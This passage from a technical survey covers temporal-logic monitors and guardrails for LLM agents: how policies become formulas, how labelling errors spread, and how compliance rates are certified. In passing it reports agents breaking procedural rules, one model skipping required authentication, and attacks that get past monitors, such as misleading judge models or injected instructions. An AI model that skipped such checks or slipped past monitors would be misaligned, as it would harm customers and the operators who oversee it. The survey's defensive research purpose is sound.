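A deterministic step then replaces each placeholder with one of ContrAgent's predicates, such as Call(refund) for p₁ and Call(approval) for p₂. The prompt includes a few examples. The output is a formula over a fixed vocabulary, which ContrAgent translates back into natural language for a person to review.

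This design prevents some mistakes, such as the model inventing a predicate the monitor can't evaluate. But the model can still write the wrong template, and the binding step can pick an existing predicate with the wrong meaning. The formula above lacks the order number, and neither step would detect this.

How much interpretation the translation needs also depends on the starting text. In SOPBench, the benchmark of operating procedures, each procedure comes as a tree of conditions, so much of the splitting and sorting is already done. For R-Judge, the collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the rules come from a list of risk types, which leaves more to interpret. In all of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, people inspected the contracts before use. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work, so their results show how well reviewed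 contracts perform, not how often the model's first draft was right.

### Specifications written entirely by a model

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write complete specifications for the retail tasks of τ-bench. The prompt contained the policy document, a description of every tool, the database queries a formula may use, and one worked example, the rule for cancelling an order. They loaded these specifications into Agent-C, which blocks calls that would violate them, and ran the ordinary retail tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. All runs conformed to the policy, and the agent completed 42.11% of the tasks. Both figures were the same with human-written specifications.

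The researchers conclude that models can act as effective intermediaries between prose policies and formal specifications, but their appendix gives reason for more caution. It includes a human-written and a model-written version of the rule for the tool that fetches a user's details. The human-written version requires the agent to have looked the user up first and to request the details of that same user. The model's version, as printed, also requires a successful lookup, but it has a wildcard in place of the user's identifier, so it doesn't check that the users match. An agent that has identified Alice could then open Bob's details, which is the same mistake as in B22, with users instead of orders.

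The model's version has a second fault. It begins with six extra conditions, one for each tool that changes an order, and each requires the agent to fetch the user's details before using that tool. The model joined them with "or":

G(cancel → O details) ∨ G(return → O details) ∨ …

Each part is vacuously true in a run that never uses its tool, and because the parts are joined by "or", one true part makes the whole line true. A run can violate the line only if it uses each of the six tools at least once before fetching any details. The model presumably should have used "and". Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct and say the extra conditions are checks that the rules for other tools already cover.

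A specification with these faults could score as well as the hand-written one because both faults make the rules too lenient, which neither conformance nor the number of completed tasks can detect. Agent-C enforces whatever specification it receives, so perfect conformance is guaranteed even when the specification is wrong. A rule that is too strict would reduce the number of completed tasks, but one that is too lenient would not. Ordinary customers don't ask for other people's details, so the missing link never mattered. The same paper includes 17 retail tasks in which a malicious user tries to get the agent to break the policy, sometimes by claiming another person's order. Those tasks would have been a better test, but the paper reports results for the model's specifications only on the ordinary tasks.

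### Rules extracted as prose

AgentPex, the system in *Willful Disobedience*, automates the first two steps and stops there. A model, GPT-5 mini in the experiments, reads the system prompt and the tool descriptions and sorts what it finds into four lists:

- rules about the agent's replies, such as "do not give subjective recommendations";
- rules about the order and combination of steps;
- pairs of tool calls that must not follow each other;
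- permitted values for the arguments of tools.

The model may extract only rules that the text states outright, and it returns an empty list if there are none. For the airline tasks, it found 68 rules about replies and 36 about steps. It also uses the user's request to predict a plan and the final state the database should reach. The rules stay in English. A model then compares the trace with each list and gives a score from 0 to 100. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much the scores change when the same model judges the same trace again.

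AgentPex was applied to 424 runs from τ²-bench. The benchmark gives a run full reward if the database ends in the right state and the agent gives the user the right information.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 140 | 144 | 140 |
| Fully rewarded | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Mean score, rules about replies | 63.6 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Mean score, rules about steps | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
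| Text and tool call in one message | 449 times | 29 times | 0 times |
| Required authentication skipped | 0 times | 0 times | 7 times |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full reward in 58 runs, and 48 of those (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Xiao and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that a test of the outcome misses violations of procedure. It does show that, but it doesn't measure how serious the violations were. Of the 723 violations that AgentPex counted in Claude's runs, 449 were messages that contained both text for the user and a tool call. The rule against this has some use, because text written along with a call can't take the call's result into account. But breaking it is much less serious than changing an account without checking whose it is, which only o4-mini did.

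ContrAgent's results on the same benchmark support this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, between 97% and 99% of the successful runs broke this rule. Xiao and colleagues also measured the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts without breaking any rule. This share was 0% in all three domains. Depending on the domain, it rose to between 19% and 59% when this one rule was left out, and to between 25% and 60% when all rules were ignored. So for this model, most of the gap between getting the right result and following the procedure came from a single sentence of the policy. Anyone who turns a policy into formulas should report violations rule by rule and ask early on which rules the owner cares about.

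How good were the extracted rules? Sharma and colleagues checked samples from the telecom tasks by hand:

- All 13 of the reported violations they examined were real.
- Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt fully, and the tenth lacked the condition under which it applied.
- Nine of ten passages from the prompt appeared among the rules, and the missing one concerned a data format.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. Even if one report in five were a false alarm, 13 reports in a row would all be correct about one time in 18. The rule without its condition shows an error to look for, because a rule missing its trigger or exception applies in situations the policy never covered.

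The same sentence can also end up in two lists. The ban on combining text with a tool call is a rule about steps, but a model may also classify it as a rule about the form of replies, and then one mistake lowers two scores. A team using formulas should remove such duplicates before counting violations.

Predicted plans need to be checked separately because they can contain steps that the policy doesn't require. In one airline run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked. AgentPex marked it down for not fetching the bookings again afterwards, a step in the model's predicted plan. The researchers defend this because tool calls can fail silently. That is a fair reason to add a rule to the policy, but not to mark down an agent that wasn't given the rule. It would help to store every property with the sentence it came from.

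Extraction happens once for each system prompt and takes five model calls and about 35,000 tokens. Judging costs more because it happens for every run, taking about nine calls, 139 seconds and two cents each time. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a strong model for extraction and a cheaper one for judging. The case for using a strong model for extraction is even better if the rules become formulas, because checking them then needs no model.

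### Well-formed and correct

A parser can confirm that a formula's brackets match and that every tool in it exists. The line with six "or"s would pass both checks. Dantas and colleagues write that, in general, most translations by language models are valid but far fewer have the right meaning. They cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct.

Those figures come from translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a planning problem by its starting facts, its goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. It is not a temporal logic, and a rule such as "no refund before an approval" needs a different kind of translation, so the error rate for policies could be higher or lower. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow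 domains.

Work on temporal logic itself helps more with the question of where translations go wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models were good at picking out the basic propositions and poor at combining them into one formula. In one case GPT-4o joined three conditions with "and" where the requirement called for an implication, and its later output built on that mistake. The paper calls such results "silent failures", because the formula is valid and nothing warns the user. In the refund policy, the same slip would turn G(refund → O approval) into

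G(refund ∧ O approval)

This requires every event in the run to be a refund. A mistake like that is easy to catch, since the first ordinary run fails. The wrong "or" in the Agent-C example is worse because it lets nearly every run pass.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a set of three datasets for testing the parts of a translation separately. It contains sentences, formulas, versions of both with placeholders, and example traces. The paper reports that existing translation systems depend on someone having inserted the placeholders correctly, and lack a good way to connect phrases to the actual predicates of a system. The aerospace result does not conflict with this, because it concerns a different task. It is easy to pick "the refund" out of a sentence, but deciding whether it refers to the refund tool, the store-credit tool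 or both requires knowledge of the system, and whether to count store credit is a policy decision. VLTL-Bench covers only 43 patterns of sentence and formula, so a good score on it would be weak evidence that a system can translate a long policy document.

One way to guarantee valid output is to stop the model from writing freely. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, break the translation of robot instructions into questions with fixed answers, which a small classifier picks. They report that this also works for propositions and temporal patterns that were not in the training data. The method suits robots with little computing power. It is attractive for policies because a person could answer the same questions, such as whether something has to happen before or after, and once or every time. A wrong answer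 still produces a valid formula, so the formula can be valid and misstate the policy.

None of this gives an error rate for translating an agent's policy into temporal logic. ContrAgent's evaluation starts from reviewed contracts, and Agent-C's counts completed tasks and violations, not correct formulas. To measure the rate, someone would have to write reference formulas for a set of real policies, have a model translate the same policies, and check whether each pair of formulas is equivalent. Even then, a mismatch would not always be a translation error, because two careful people can interpret "a refund above $100" differently.

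### Writing the formulas by hand

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translating from prose. In AgentLTL, the author writes each constraint directly over the signatures of the tools, meaning their names and the names and types of their arguments. The recorded call and its result supply the values. Nobody has to guess which tool "the refund" refers to, because the author starts by naming the tool. A program can also check the constraint against the signatures before any run and reject a misspelled tool or a missing argument, which removes one source of vacuous passes.

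Writing the formulas takes expert time. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that, in a real deployment, domain experts have to write the constraints. Their own experiments didn't require this, because a program carried out each procedure correctly and they derived the constraints from the resulting trace. They did not study how people write constraints, what goes wrong when a procedure is misspecified, or how such errors affect the scores. Even modest policies take considerable work. ContrAgent needs dozens of contracts on SOPBench, and each may involve several decisions like those about the $100 limit.

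Writing formulas by hand doesn't remove the ambiguity either. An engineer who types refund(o, m) ∧ m > 100 has interpreted the limit as applying to each refund, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice, and the formula doesn't record that choice. Agent-C's hand-written gift-card condition omits the word "existing" from the policy.

A team could combine the two approaches by putting the tool signatures into a model's prompt, as Kamath and colleagues do, so that its formulas use the same names an engineer would. The model would draft the formulas and list the readings it rejected for each one. The experts would then spend their time on questions such as whether two refunds of $90 need an approval, which a supervisor can answer in a minute without seeing a formula.

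## Handling conditions that depend on meaning

The refund policy's pressure clause still has no formula, because only the wording of a message can show whether the agent pressured the customer. Other policies contain similar clauses, for example that an answer must be supported by the sources, or that private data must stay inside the company. Kekatos and colleagues call such rules content-semantic and say their monitors cannot check them. A specification author can leave such a rule out, replace it with something observable, or use a classifier or language model to evaluate the predicate while keeping the temporal part of the formula exact.

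### Leaving the clause out or finding a stand-in

Leaving out a clause does not harm the rest of the specification, but it can leave a large gap in coverage. Xiao and colleagues found that 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. In some of them, the agent did what the attacker wanted in its reply to the user, which a rule about tool calls cannot check.

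A stand-in is a condition that a program can test and that usually holds when the condition that matters does. For text, ContrAgent has the predicate Said(p), which is true if the model's output matches a pattern p. The shop could use it to check for phrases such as "last chance" and "expires today". This would flag an agent that truthfully warns a customer about a deadline, and it would miss "most people in your position just accept the store credit". If the agent has to offer store credit through a tool, the shop could instead limit it to one offer per order. That limit is harder to get around by rewording, but it only stops the agent from badgering the customer with repeated offers.

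Checks for private data usually rely on where the data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions that attaches to every value a record of its sources and of who may read it. "Private" can then mean that the recipient is not among the permitted readers, which can be checked without interpreting the text. Labels of this kind tend to spread. In CaMeLoT, a value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them, and the researchers accept that this can block safe plans. ContrAgent's check on where values came from can instead miss cases, because it recognises a copied account number but not information that a model has paraphrased.

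### Letting a model decide the predicate

Cohen and colleagues introduced TemporalGuard in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026). According to *SoK*, the system turns each message into truth values for a set of predicates, then checks formulas about the past against those values.

Suppose the shop spells out part of its pressure clause: once a customer has declined store credit, the agent must not offer it again. A language model reads each message and answers two questions. Does the agent offer store credit here? Does the customer decline it here? The formula does the rest:

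G(offers_credit → ¬O declines_credit)

If the model marks message 4 as a refusal and message 9 as an offer, the monitor reports a violation at message 9. With the formula, the model classifies one message at a time instead of having to read the whole conversation, find both messages and get their order right. A reviewer who doubts the verdict can check it by reading those two messages.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that when linear temporal logic handles the temporal part of a rule, small models that only assign labels match or exceed frontier models that judge violations directly. The benefit should be greatest for rules with real temporal structure. For a rule such as "no message may threaten the customer", the formula adds little because nearly all the difficulty is in assigning the label.

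Some kinds of pressure build up over several messages. Five friendly reminders in an hour may each pass when judged alone, so the model needs the earlier messages too, and its task then starts to resemble judging the whole conversation. It is simpler to have the model label each message separately, for example as a reminder or not, and use a counter to total the labels.

A model may also label the same message differently each time, so checking the same trace again could give a different verdict. Storing each label in the log, with the model's version and the prompt, makes the verdict reproducible, though not more accurate.

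The labelled text can also contain an attack on the model that labels it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that language models used as judges are vulnerable to text optimised to mislead them. CaMeL limits the damage by having a quarantined model with no tools read the untrusted text and return only structured values. Planted text can then change a value but can't issue instructions to the planning model. A labelling model that has no tools and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" is protected in the same way. An attacker can still flip a label, which is sometimes enough for the attack to succeed.

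### How errors spread through a formula

Suppose the model wrongly marks 1% of harmless steps as pressure, and its errors are independent. A clean run passes G ¬pressure only if the model makes no such error at any step. Over 50 steps, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so 39.5% of clean runs raise a false alarm. The false alarm rate is 9.6% for 10 steps and 86.6% for 200. Reducing it to 5% for 50 steps would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

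The author can avoid much of this by asking the model less often. In the formula

G(message_to_customer → ¬pressure)

an exact test of the tool name decides the first half, and the model labels only the messages. If five of the 50 steps are messages, 4.9% of clean runs raise a false alarm.

Other operators spread errors differently:

| Formula and the predicate the model decides | Effect of one wrong "true" | Effect of one wrong "false" |
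|---|---|---|
| G ¬pressure, pressure | A clean run fails. | One pressuring message goes unnoticed. |
| G(refund → F confirms), confirms | A later message wrongly counts as the confirmation, so a missing one goes unnoticed. | A run with a single real confirmation fails. |
| G(offers_credit → ¬O declines_credit), declines_credit | Every later offer counts as a violation. | If the customer refused only once, every repeated offer passes. |

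With "eventually", a long run gives the model more chances to hide a real violation. If the agent never confirms a refund and 20 messages follow, a 1% rate of wrong "confirms" labels hides the omission in 18.2% of such runs. With "once", an error stays in the history for good, as when the abstraction took Slack invitations for approvals. "Since" can limit how long it lasts. If the policy lets the agent offer credit again after the customer asks for it, the formula becomes

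G(offers_credit → ¬(¬asks_for_credit S declines_credit))

and a wrong refusal stops mattering at the customer's next request.

Errors in one run are rarely independent, because the same agent writes all the messages, often in the same phrases. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, between 1% and 50% of clean runs raise a false alarm, depending on how the errors are distributed. The share is 1% if all the errors fall in the same runs and 50% if no run has more than one. For example, the model might mislabel the standard warning for one product. If that product comes up in 5% of runs, and the model mislabels 20% of the steps in those runs and none elsewhere, the average error rate is still 1% per step. About 5% of clean runs then raise a false alarm, including nearly every clean run about that product.

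A model is more likely to miss every violation in a run when its errors are correlated. Say it overlooks 10% of pressuring messages, and an agent sends three in one run. If the errors are independent, the model misses all three in 0.1% of such runs. If the agent uses the same phrase three times and the model either recognises that phrase or doesn't, it misses all three in 10%. Asking the same model again doesn't help much, since it will probably misread the phrase again. Because errors can be correlated, a team should estimate its false alarm rate by counting alarms on whole clean runs, with a confidence interval, instead of calculating it from the error rate per message.

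### Labels that express doubt

A model that must answer yes or no may mislabel any borderline message, so it helps to allow a third answer, "unsure". G ¬pressure is then false if any step is labelled "pressure", unsure if no step is labelled "pressure" but at least one is labelled "unsure", and true otherwise. An unsure verdict differs from an open verdict on an unfinished trace because later events can settle whether a confirmation arrives but not what an old message meant.

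Allowing the model to answer "unsure" creates work for human reviewers. Suppose it cuts the rate of wrong "pressure" labels from 1% to 0.1% per step, while the model answers "unsure" on another 2% of harmless steps. The share of clean 50-step runs with a definite false alarm falls from 39.5% to 4.9%, but 64% of clean runs now contain at least one "unsure" label. A reviewer would have to read an average of one message per run, which may be manageable for a shop that handles a hundred refunds a day but not for one that handles a hundred thousand.

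The specification can also require a check before the agent acts on a doubtful label. For example, CaMeLoT has a rule for security staff that if the quarantined model supplied a computer's name, the agent may not disconnect that computer from the network until it has called a tool that confirms the name. The shop could likewise require a supervisor to see any message labelled "unsure" before it goes out.

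Probabilities keep more information. If pᵢ is the probability that message i contains pressure, and the messages are independent, the probability that the whole run is clean is the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms. Fifty messages at 1% each give 60.5% again, this time as the probability that the run really is clean. The calculation is right only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred messages rated 1% contains pressure. If the model never gives a probability below 1%, even for "Your refund is on its way", every long run will look suspicious.

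A single probability also can't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace it with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. From r observations in favour and s against,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W),

where W is a constant, often 2. Four observations on each side give b = 0.4, d = 0.4 and u = 0.2. No observations give u = 1. The expected probability is b + a·u, where a is the probability assumed in advance. With a = 0.5 it is 50% in both cases, but only in the case with no observations is it clear that more evidence would help.

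The temporal operators then combine these opinions over the run, and thresholds on b, d and u turn the result into a verdict. The specification writer chooses the rule for combining opinions. One rule adds up independent evidence, while another averages dependent evidence, so that five readings of one message by the same model don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. Herd and colleagues deliberately set no default, so the specification writer has to work out how the errors are related.

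The paper's main reading of the operators treats every observation as evidence about one lasting fact, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". That would suit "the customer is a minor", where evidence builds up over a conversation, but not pressure, because 49 polite messages are no evidence that the fiftieth was polite. If each message counts as one observation and the rule adds them up, 49 polite messages and one threat give a belief of 49/52 = 0.94 that the agent applies no pressure. The paper has a shortcut that ends "always" at a decisive violation, but the formula applies the test to the accumulated evidence, while the explanation next to it describes a test of the current step only. For the pressure clause, the shortcut has to test the current message.

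### Testing whether an answer has support

Elkoussy and Perez tested a stand-in for "the answer has support in what the agent read". Let ent(a) be the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer a, and out(τ) those in the tool results of the trace τ. The grounding predicate is

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

A text pattern extracts the items from the answer, and a parser extracts them from the tool results, so the test needs no language model. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers wrote ten questions for each of 16 Python code repositories, each asking where a function or class was defined. Three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Gemma-4-31B-IT) answered using tools for listing directories and reading files. Each model answered every question twice under an ordinary prompt and twice under a strict prompt, which told it to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. This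 produced 1,917 valid traces.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then read each question, trace and answer five times and judged whether the trace supported every claim. It agreed with the predicate on 77.6% of traces, which sounds good until one looks at how rarely either accepts an answer. The predicate passed 20.9% of them and the judge 6.4%. Two methods that accept answers at those rates, with no connection between them, would agree on 75.4% of traces. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond chance:

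κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the predicate more often, on 79.1% of traces.

The published rates also determine how the two sets of verdicts overlap:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate passes | 2.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
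| Predicate fails | 3.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

More than half of the answers the judge accepted fail the predicate, so the judge does not treat passing it as necessary for support. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats it as necessary but not sufficient, and they are right only that it is not sufficient.

The definition can cause either kind of disagreement. If the tool results mention both parse and io.py, the answer "parse is in io.py" passes even if parse is in another file. An answer that says a function takes 3 arguments fails if no tool result contains a 3, even though the agent only had to count the arguments. We can't tell from the comparison which method was right more often, because the judge is also a model that makes mistakes. Finding out would take a sample of traces labelled by people.

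Refusals pass vacuously because they name no items to check. The strict prompt raised the share of Gemma's correct answers that pass from 0% to 3.4%, and the share of its incorrect answers that pass from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the additional passes were refusals. An honest refusal may be the best answer available, but it is not a supported claim about the code. Counting refusals separately and requiring every other answer to name at least one item would fix this.

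The overall pass rate also depends heavily on Qwen3.5-9B, which produced about 85% of the passing traces and usually answered incorrectly. Only about 9% of passing traces contained a correct answer. The two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but almost all of their correct answers failed the predicate. They may have been answering from memory. Under the ordinary prompt, correctness fell from 52.0% on the most popular repositories to 24.0% on the least popular, which the models presumably saw less of in training. Elkoussy and Perez warn that popular repositories also differ in size and complexity, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

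### Two results on R-Judge

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 are labelled unsafe and 270 safe. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five generic properties on all of them, and Xiao and colleagues ran contracts written from the benchmark's own list of ten risk types:

| | Five generic properties | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records flagged (recall) | 23.6% | 87.0% |
| Safe records flagged | 16.3% | about 3% |
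| Flagged records that were unsafe (precision) | 61.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 34.1% | 91.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The left column's precision and F1 follow from the counts of 71 unsafe and 44 safe records flagged, and ContrAgent's F1 of 3% follows from its precision and recall. On this collection, a program that flags every record without judging it scores 69.0%, so the 74.4% that Xiao and colleagues cite for GPT-4o is only a little better. They put the human baseline at about 89%.

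Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low recall to the benchmark, R-Judge. Most of its unsafe records involve a privacy leak, misinformation or bad advice, which can't be detected from the structure of the trace. They expect any rule-based checker of single calls to do no better, and conclude that R-Judge marks the limit of structural checking. ContrAgent's recall of 87% is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since it also checks fixed rules without using a model. Xiao and colleagues describe only the records ContrAgent missed, about 13% of the unsafe ones, as semantic.

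Part of the explanation is what the predicates can check. The generic properties check only for an approval before a risky action, and since R-Judge has almost no approvals, they flag nearly every action of a risky type. ContrAgent's predicates can also search arguments, tool results and messages for text patterns. These patterns are proxies for meaning, and they may be good ones on R-Judge.

The rest is probably due to the rules' origins. Kekatos and colleagues wrote theirs for agents in general and fixed the keywords before they measured any results. The contracts come from a document that names the kinds of risk in the test records, so their authors knew what to look for. Xiao and colleagues say their contract on reconfirming before a send drives their R-Judge results, but as printed it is close to one of the generic properties. On records with almost no approvals, that formula alone would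 also flag harmless sends, so the 97% precision must depend on how the predicates select the sends, or on other contracts.

Writing rules from a list of known risks is reasonable, and a company with a good list should do the same. But the 91.8% measures how well contracts detect risks that their writers had read about, in records from the benchmark that supplied the list. It doesn't measure how well they would detect an eleventh kind of risk, or the same ten in different wording. The generic properties come closer to a test on unseen risks, because nobody wrote them for R-Judge, but their poor result is hard to interpret because the records lack the approvals that the properties check for. A better test would be to write contracts from nine of the ten risk types, measure recall on records of the tenth, and repeat this for each type.

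## Stating properties of behaviour known only as frequencies

A formula judges one run, but the people who deploy an agent usually want to know about all the runs it will make. After a clean refund session, the shop might want to claim any of these:

- The agent complied with the approval clause in this run.
- On the shop's usual mix of refund requests, the agent complies in at least 99% of runs.
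- The agent treats two customers with the same order and the same complaint alike.

A monitor can check only the claim about this run. A single trace without a violation is consistent with a violation rate of 0% or 50%. It also can't show that two customers are treated equally, because it includes only one of them.

### Conditions on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider gave a general theory of conditions of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A property is a set of permitted traces, so each trace can be checked separately. *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, so checking one means determining whether all the agent's traces together form a permitted set.

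The logic HyperLTL expresses such conditions by adding quantifiers over traces to linear temporal logic. Equal treatment could be written as

∀π ∀π′ (same_case(π, π′) → (F refund_π ↔ F refund_π′))

Here π and π′ stand for runs, and refund_π means a refund in run π. For any two runs on the same case, the agent must give a refund in both or in neither. Someone has to define "same case" by listing the facts that are allowed to affect the outcome, such as the price, and leaving out those that aren't, such as the customer's name. *SoK* raises the same question about automated fact-checkers, which should give the same verdict on a claim when someone rewords it.

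Two finished runs that differ refute this formula, whatever the agent does in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty "hypersafety" if, whenever it is violated, a finite set of finite observations can refute it permanently. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) shows how to build monitors for all hypersafety properties over a fixed number of traces.

When new runs keep arriving, the monitor has to store old ones to compare them with, and storing every run would take memory that grows with the number of runs. The method in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) stores only a subset that is guaranteed to give the same verdicts as the full set. For equal treatment, one stored run per distinct case is enough, because a new run that agrees with it also agrees with all the other runs of that case.

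Some hyperproperties require that a certain run exists. Non-interference, a classic condition from computer security, requires that one user's secret actions make no difference to what another user can see. In one form, it requires every run to have a matching run that leaves out the secret actions and looks the same to the second user. A log can't refute this, because the matching run may not have happened yet.

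The strict version of equal treatment is too demanding for an agent whose behaviour varies. If the agent grants a refund in 90% of runs on a case, two runs on that case differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. So 18% of matched pairs would differ even if the customer's name had no effect. The shop would do better to require that the grant rates for two groups of customers be within, say, two percentage points of each other.

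That requirement, like the claim about 99%, depends on how often each run occurs. Two agents can have the same set of possible runs while one breaks the rule 1% of the time and the other 50%. A set of traces doesn't include these frequencies, so the claim has to be about traces together with their probabilities. The evidence for it is therefore statistical.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent breaks the approval clause with probability q in each run, independently of other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, 299 clean runs have a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, and if q is higher they are even less likely. A team that sees 299 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1%. The number needed is roughly 3/q:

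| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% means that the test wrongly passes at most one in twenty of the agents that violate the rule in 1% of runs or more. It doesn't follow that this agent has a 95% chance of having a violation rate below 1%.

A plan that tolerates one violation needs 473 runs, and the team has to choose that plan in advance. Suppose the team instead plans for 299 runs, sees one violation, and continues to 473 because one violation in 473 would also pass. An agent with a violation rate of exactly 1% then passes 7.6% of the time, because it gets a second chance.

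The same kind of bound can serve as a regression test. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies, passes an agent only if the lower confidence bound on its pass rate reaches the required threshold. With a threshold of 90% and an exact bound at 95% confidence, an agent needs at least 96 compliant runs out of 100 to pass.

Estimating a rate takes far more runs than ruling out a high one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is sufficient whatever the true rate is. To get within ε of it with error probability α, one needs

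N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05 this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Comparing two groups of customers takes about 21,900 runs per group if both estimates must be within one percentage point with 95% confidence overall.

Sequential tests evaluate the results after each run and can stop early. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares Hoeffding's bound with the sequential probability ratio test, which decides between two candidate rates. To tell 95% compliance from 85%, the sequential test needs roughly 58 sessions, while Hoeffding's bound needs 184. At a precision of 0.01, they need about 300 and 18,445 sessions respectively. The comparison slightly favours the sequential test, because deciding which side of a gap a rate lies on is easier than estimating the rate.

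A team can run such a test as a bet against the claim that compliance is at most 85%. The stake starts at 1. Each compliant run multiplies it by 0.95/0.85 = 1.118, and each violation multiplies it by 0.05/0.15 = 0.333. If compliance is exactly 85%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.85 × 1.118 + 0.15 × 0.333 = 1. It then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so a team that sees it reach 20 can reject the claim at 95% confidence. Reaching 20 takes 27 compliant runs if there are no violations, and each violation adds about ten more.

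This bound holds whenever the team decides to stop, so it suits a team that monitors results on a dashboard. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of compliance in each run, given everything that came before, is at most 85% if the claim is true. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, tests of this kind wrongly certified an agent in at most 4.71% of trials.

### What the numbers assume

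The figure of 299 assumes that the runs are independent, that their tasks come from the same mix the agent will meet in use, and that the versions of the model, prompt and tools stay fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues state the scope of every certificate, naming the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents, and make no claim outside it.

Repeating a few tasks many times produces runs that are not independent. Suppose a team runs ten tasks 30 times each and gets 300 clean runs. If the agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given task, the team has only ten independent observations, and ten clean observations rule out only rates above 26%. Running more tasks with fewer repeats would have been a better use of the 300 runs.

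Rare tasks can be absent from the sample. If one request in 500 involves a refund that a supervisor has already refused, a random sample of 299 runs has a 55% chance of containing no such request. The agent could fail all such requests and still have a violation rate of 0.2%, so "below 1%" would be true but wouldn't help the supervisor. Testing those requests separately, with their own 299 runs, would address this.

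The mix of tasks changes as users adapt. A phrase that gets a refund without approval might turn up once in 10,000 ordinary sessions. If somebody posts it online, it could turn up in hundreds of sessions a day, and the old estimate would no longer apply. Attackers look for such phrases, so a rate measured on ordinary customers is weak evidence about security.

Strictly speaking, the count must start again whenever the model, prompt or set of tools changes. A company that updates every week can't do 18,445 runs each time, but it may manage 299 for the clauses that protect money. It should also record the exact model version with each trace, so that it doesn't unknowingly pool runs from before and after a change.

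### Contracts with probabilities in them

Varun Bhardwaj's first paper on Agent Behavioral Contracts, also from 2026, made the probability part of the specification. The second paper restates the framework in full. A contract lists preconditions on the starting state, hard and soft constraints, and recovery actions for the soft ones. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but a soft constraint may fail temporarily. C_soft(t) is the share of soft constraints that hold at turn t.

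An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of a given length if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

- with probability at least p, no hard constraint fails at any turn;
- with probability at least p, every time C_soft drops below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or above within k turns.

For the shop, the approval and amount clauses would be hard constraints. Suppose the shop also has four soft constraints on the style of messages, with δ = 0.1 and k = 2. A message that breaks one of them lowers C_soft to 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1 − δ = 0.9, and the agent has two turns to recover. With δ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75, so the agent could break the same constraint at every turn without falling below it. Whoever picks δ therefore has to know how many soft constraints there are.

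The two conditions are separate, so an agent can meet each with p = 0.95 while only 90% of its sessions meet both. *AgentAssay* also explains the notation differently, with k as a number of consecutive observations and δ as a limit on drift. Two certificates with the same three numbers may therefore mean different things.

Drift, in this framework, is a score between 0 and 1. By default, it gives 60% of the weight to broken constraints and 40% to how far the agent's recent choice of actions has moved from a reference session. A change in the score could be an early sign that a model has changed, but a change in what customers ask for would also move it. Bhardwaj and colleagues model drift as a random process that rises at a rate α and that recovery pulls back at a rate γ, with a long-run average of α/γ. Their design criterion, γ > α, keeps this average below 1, which guarantees very little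 because the score can't exceed 1 anyway. A shop would want α/γ to be far smaller.

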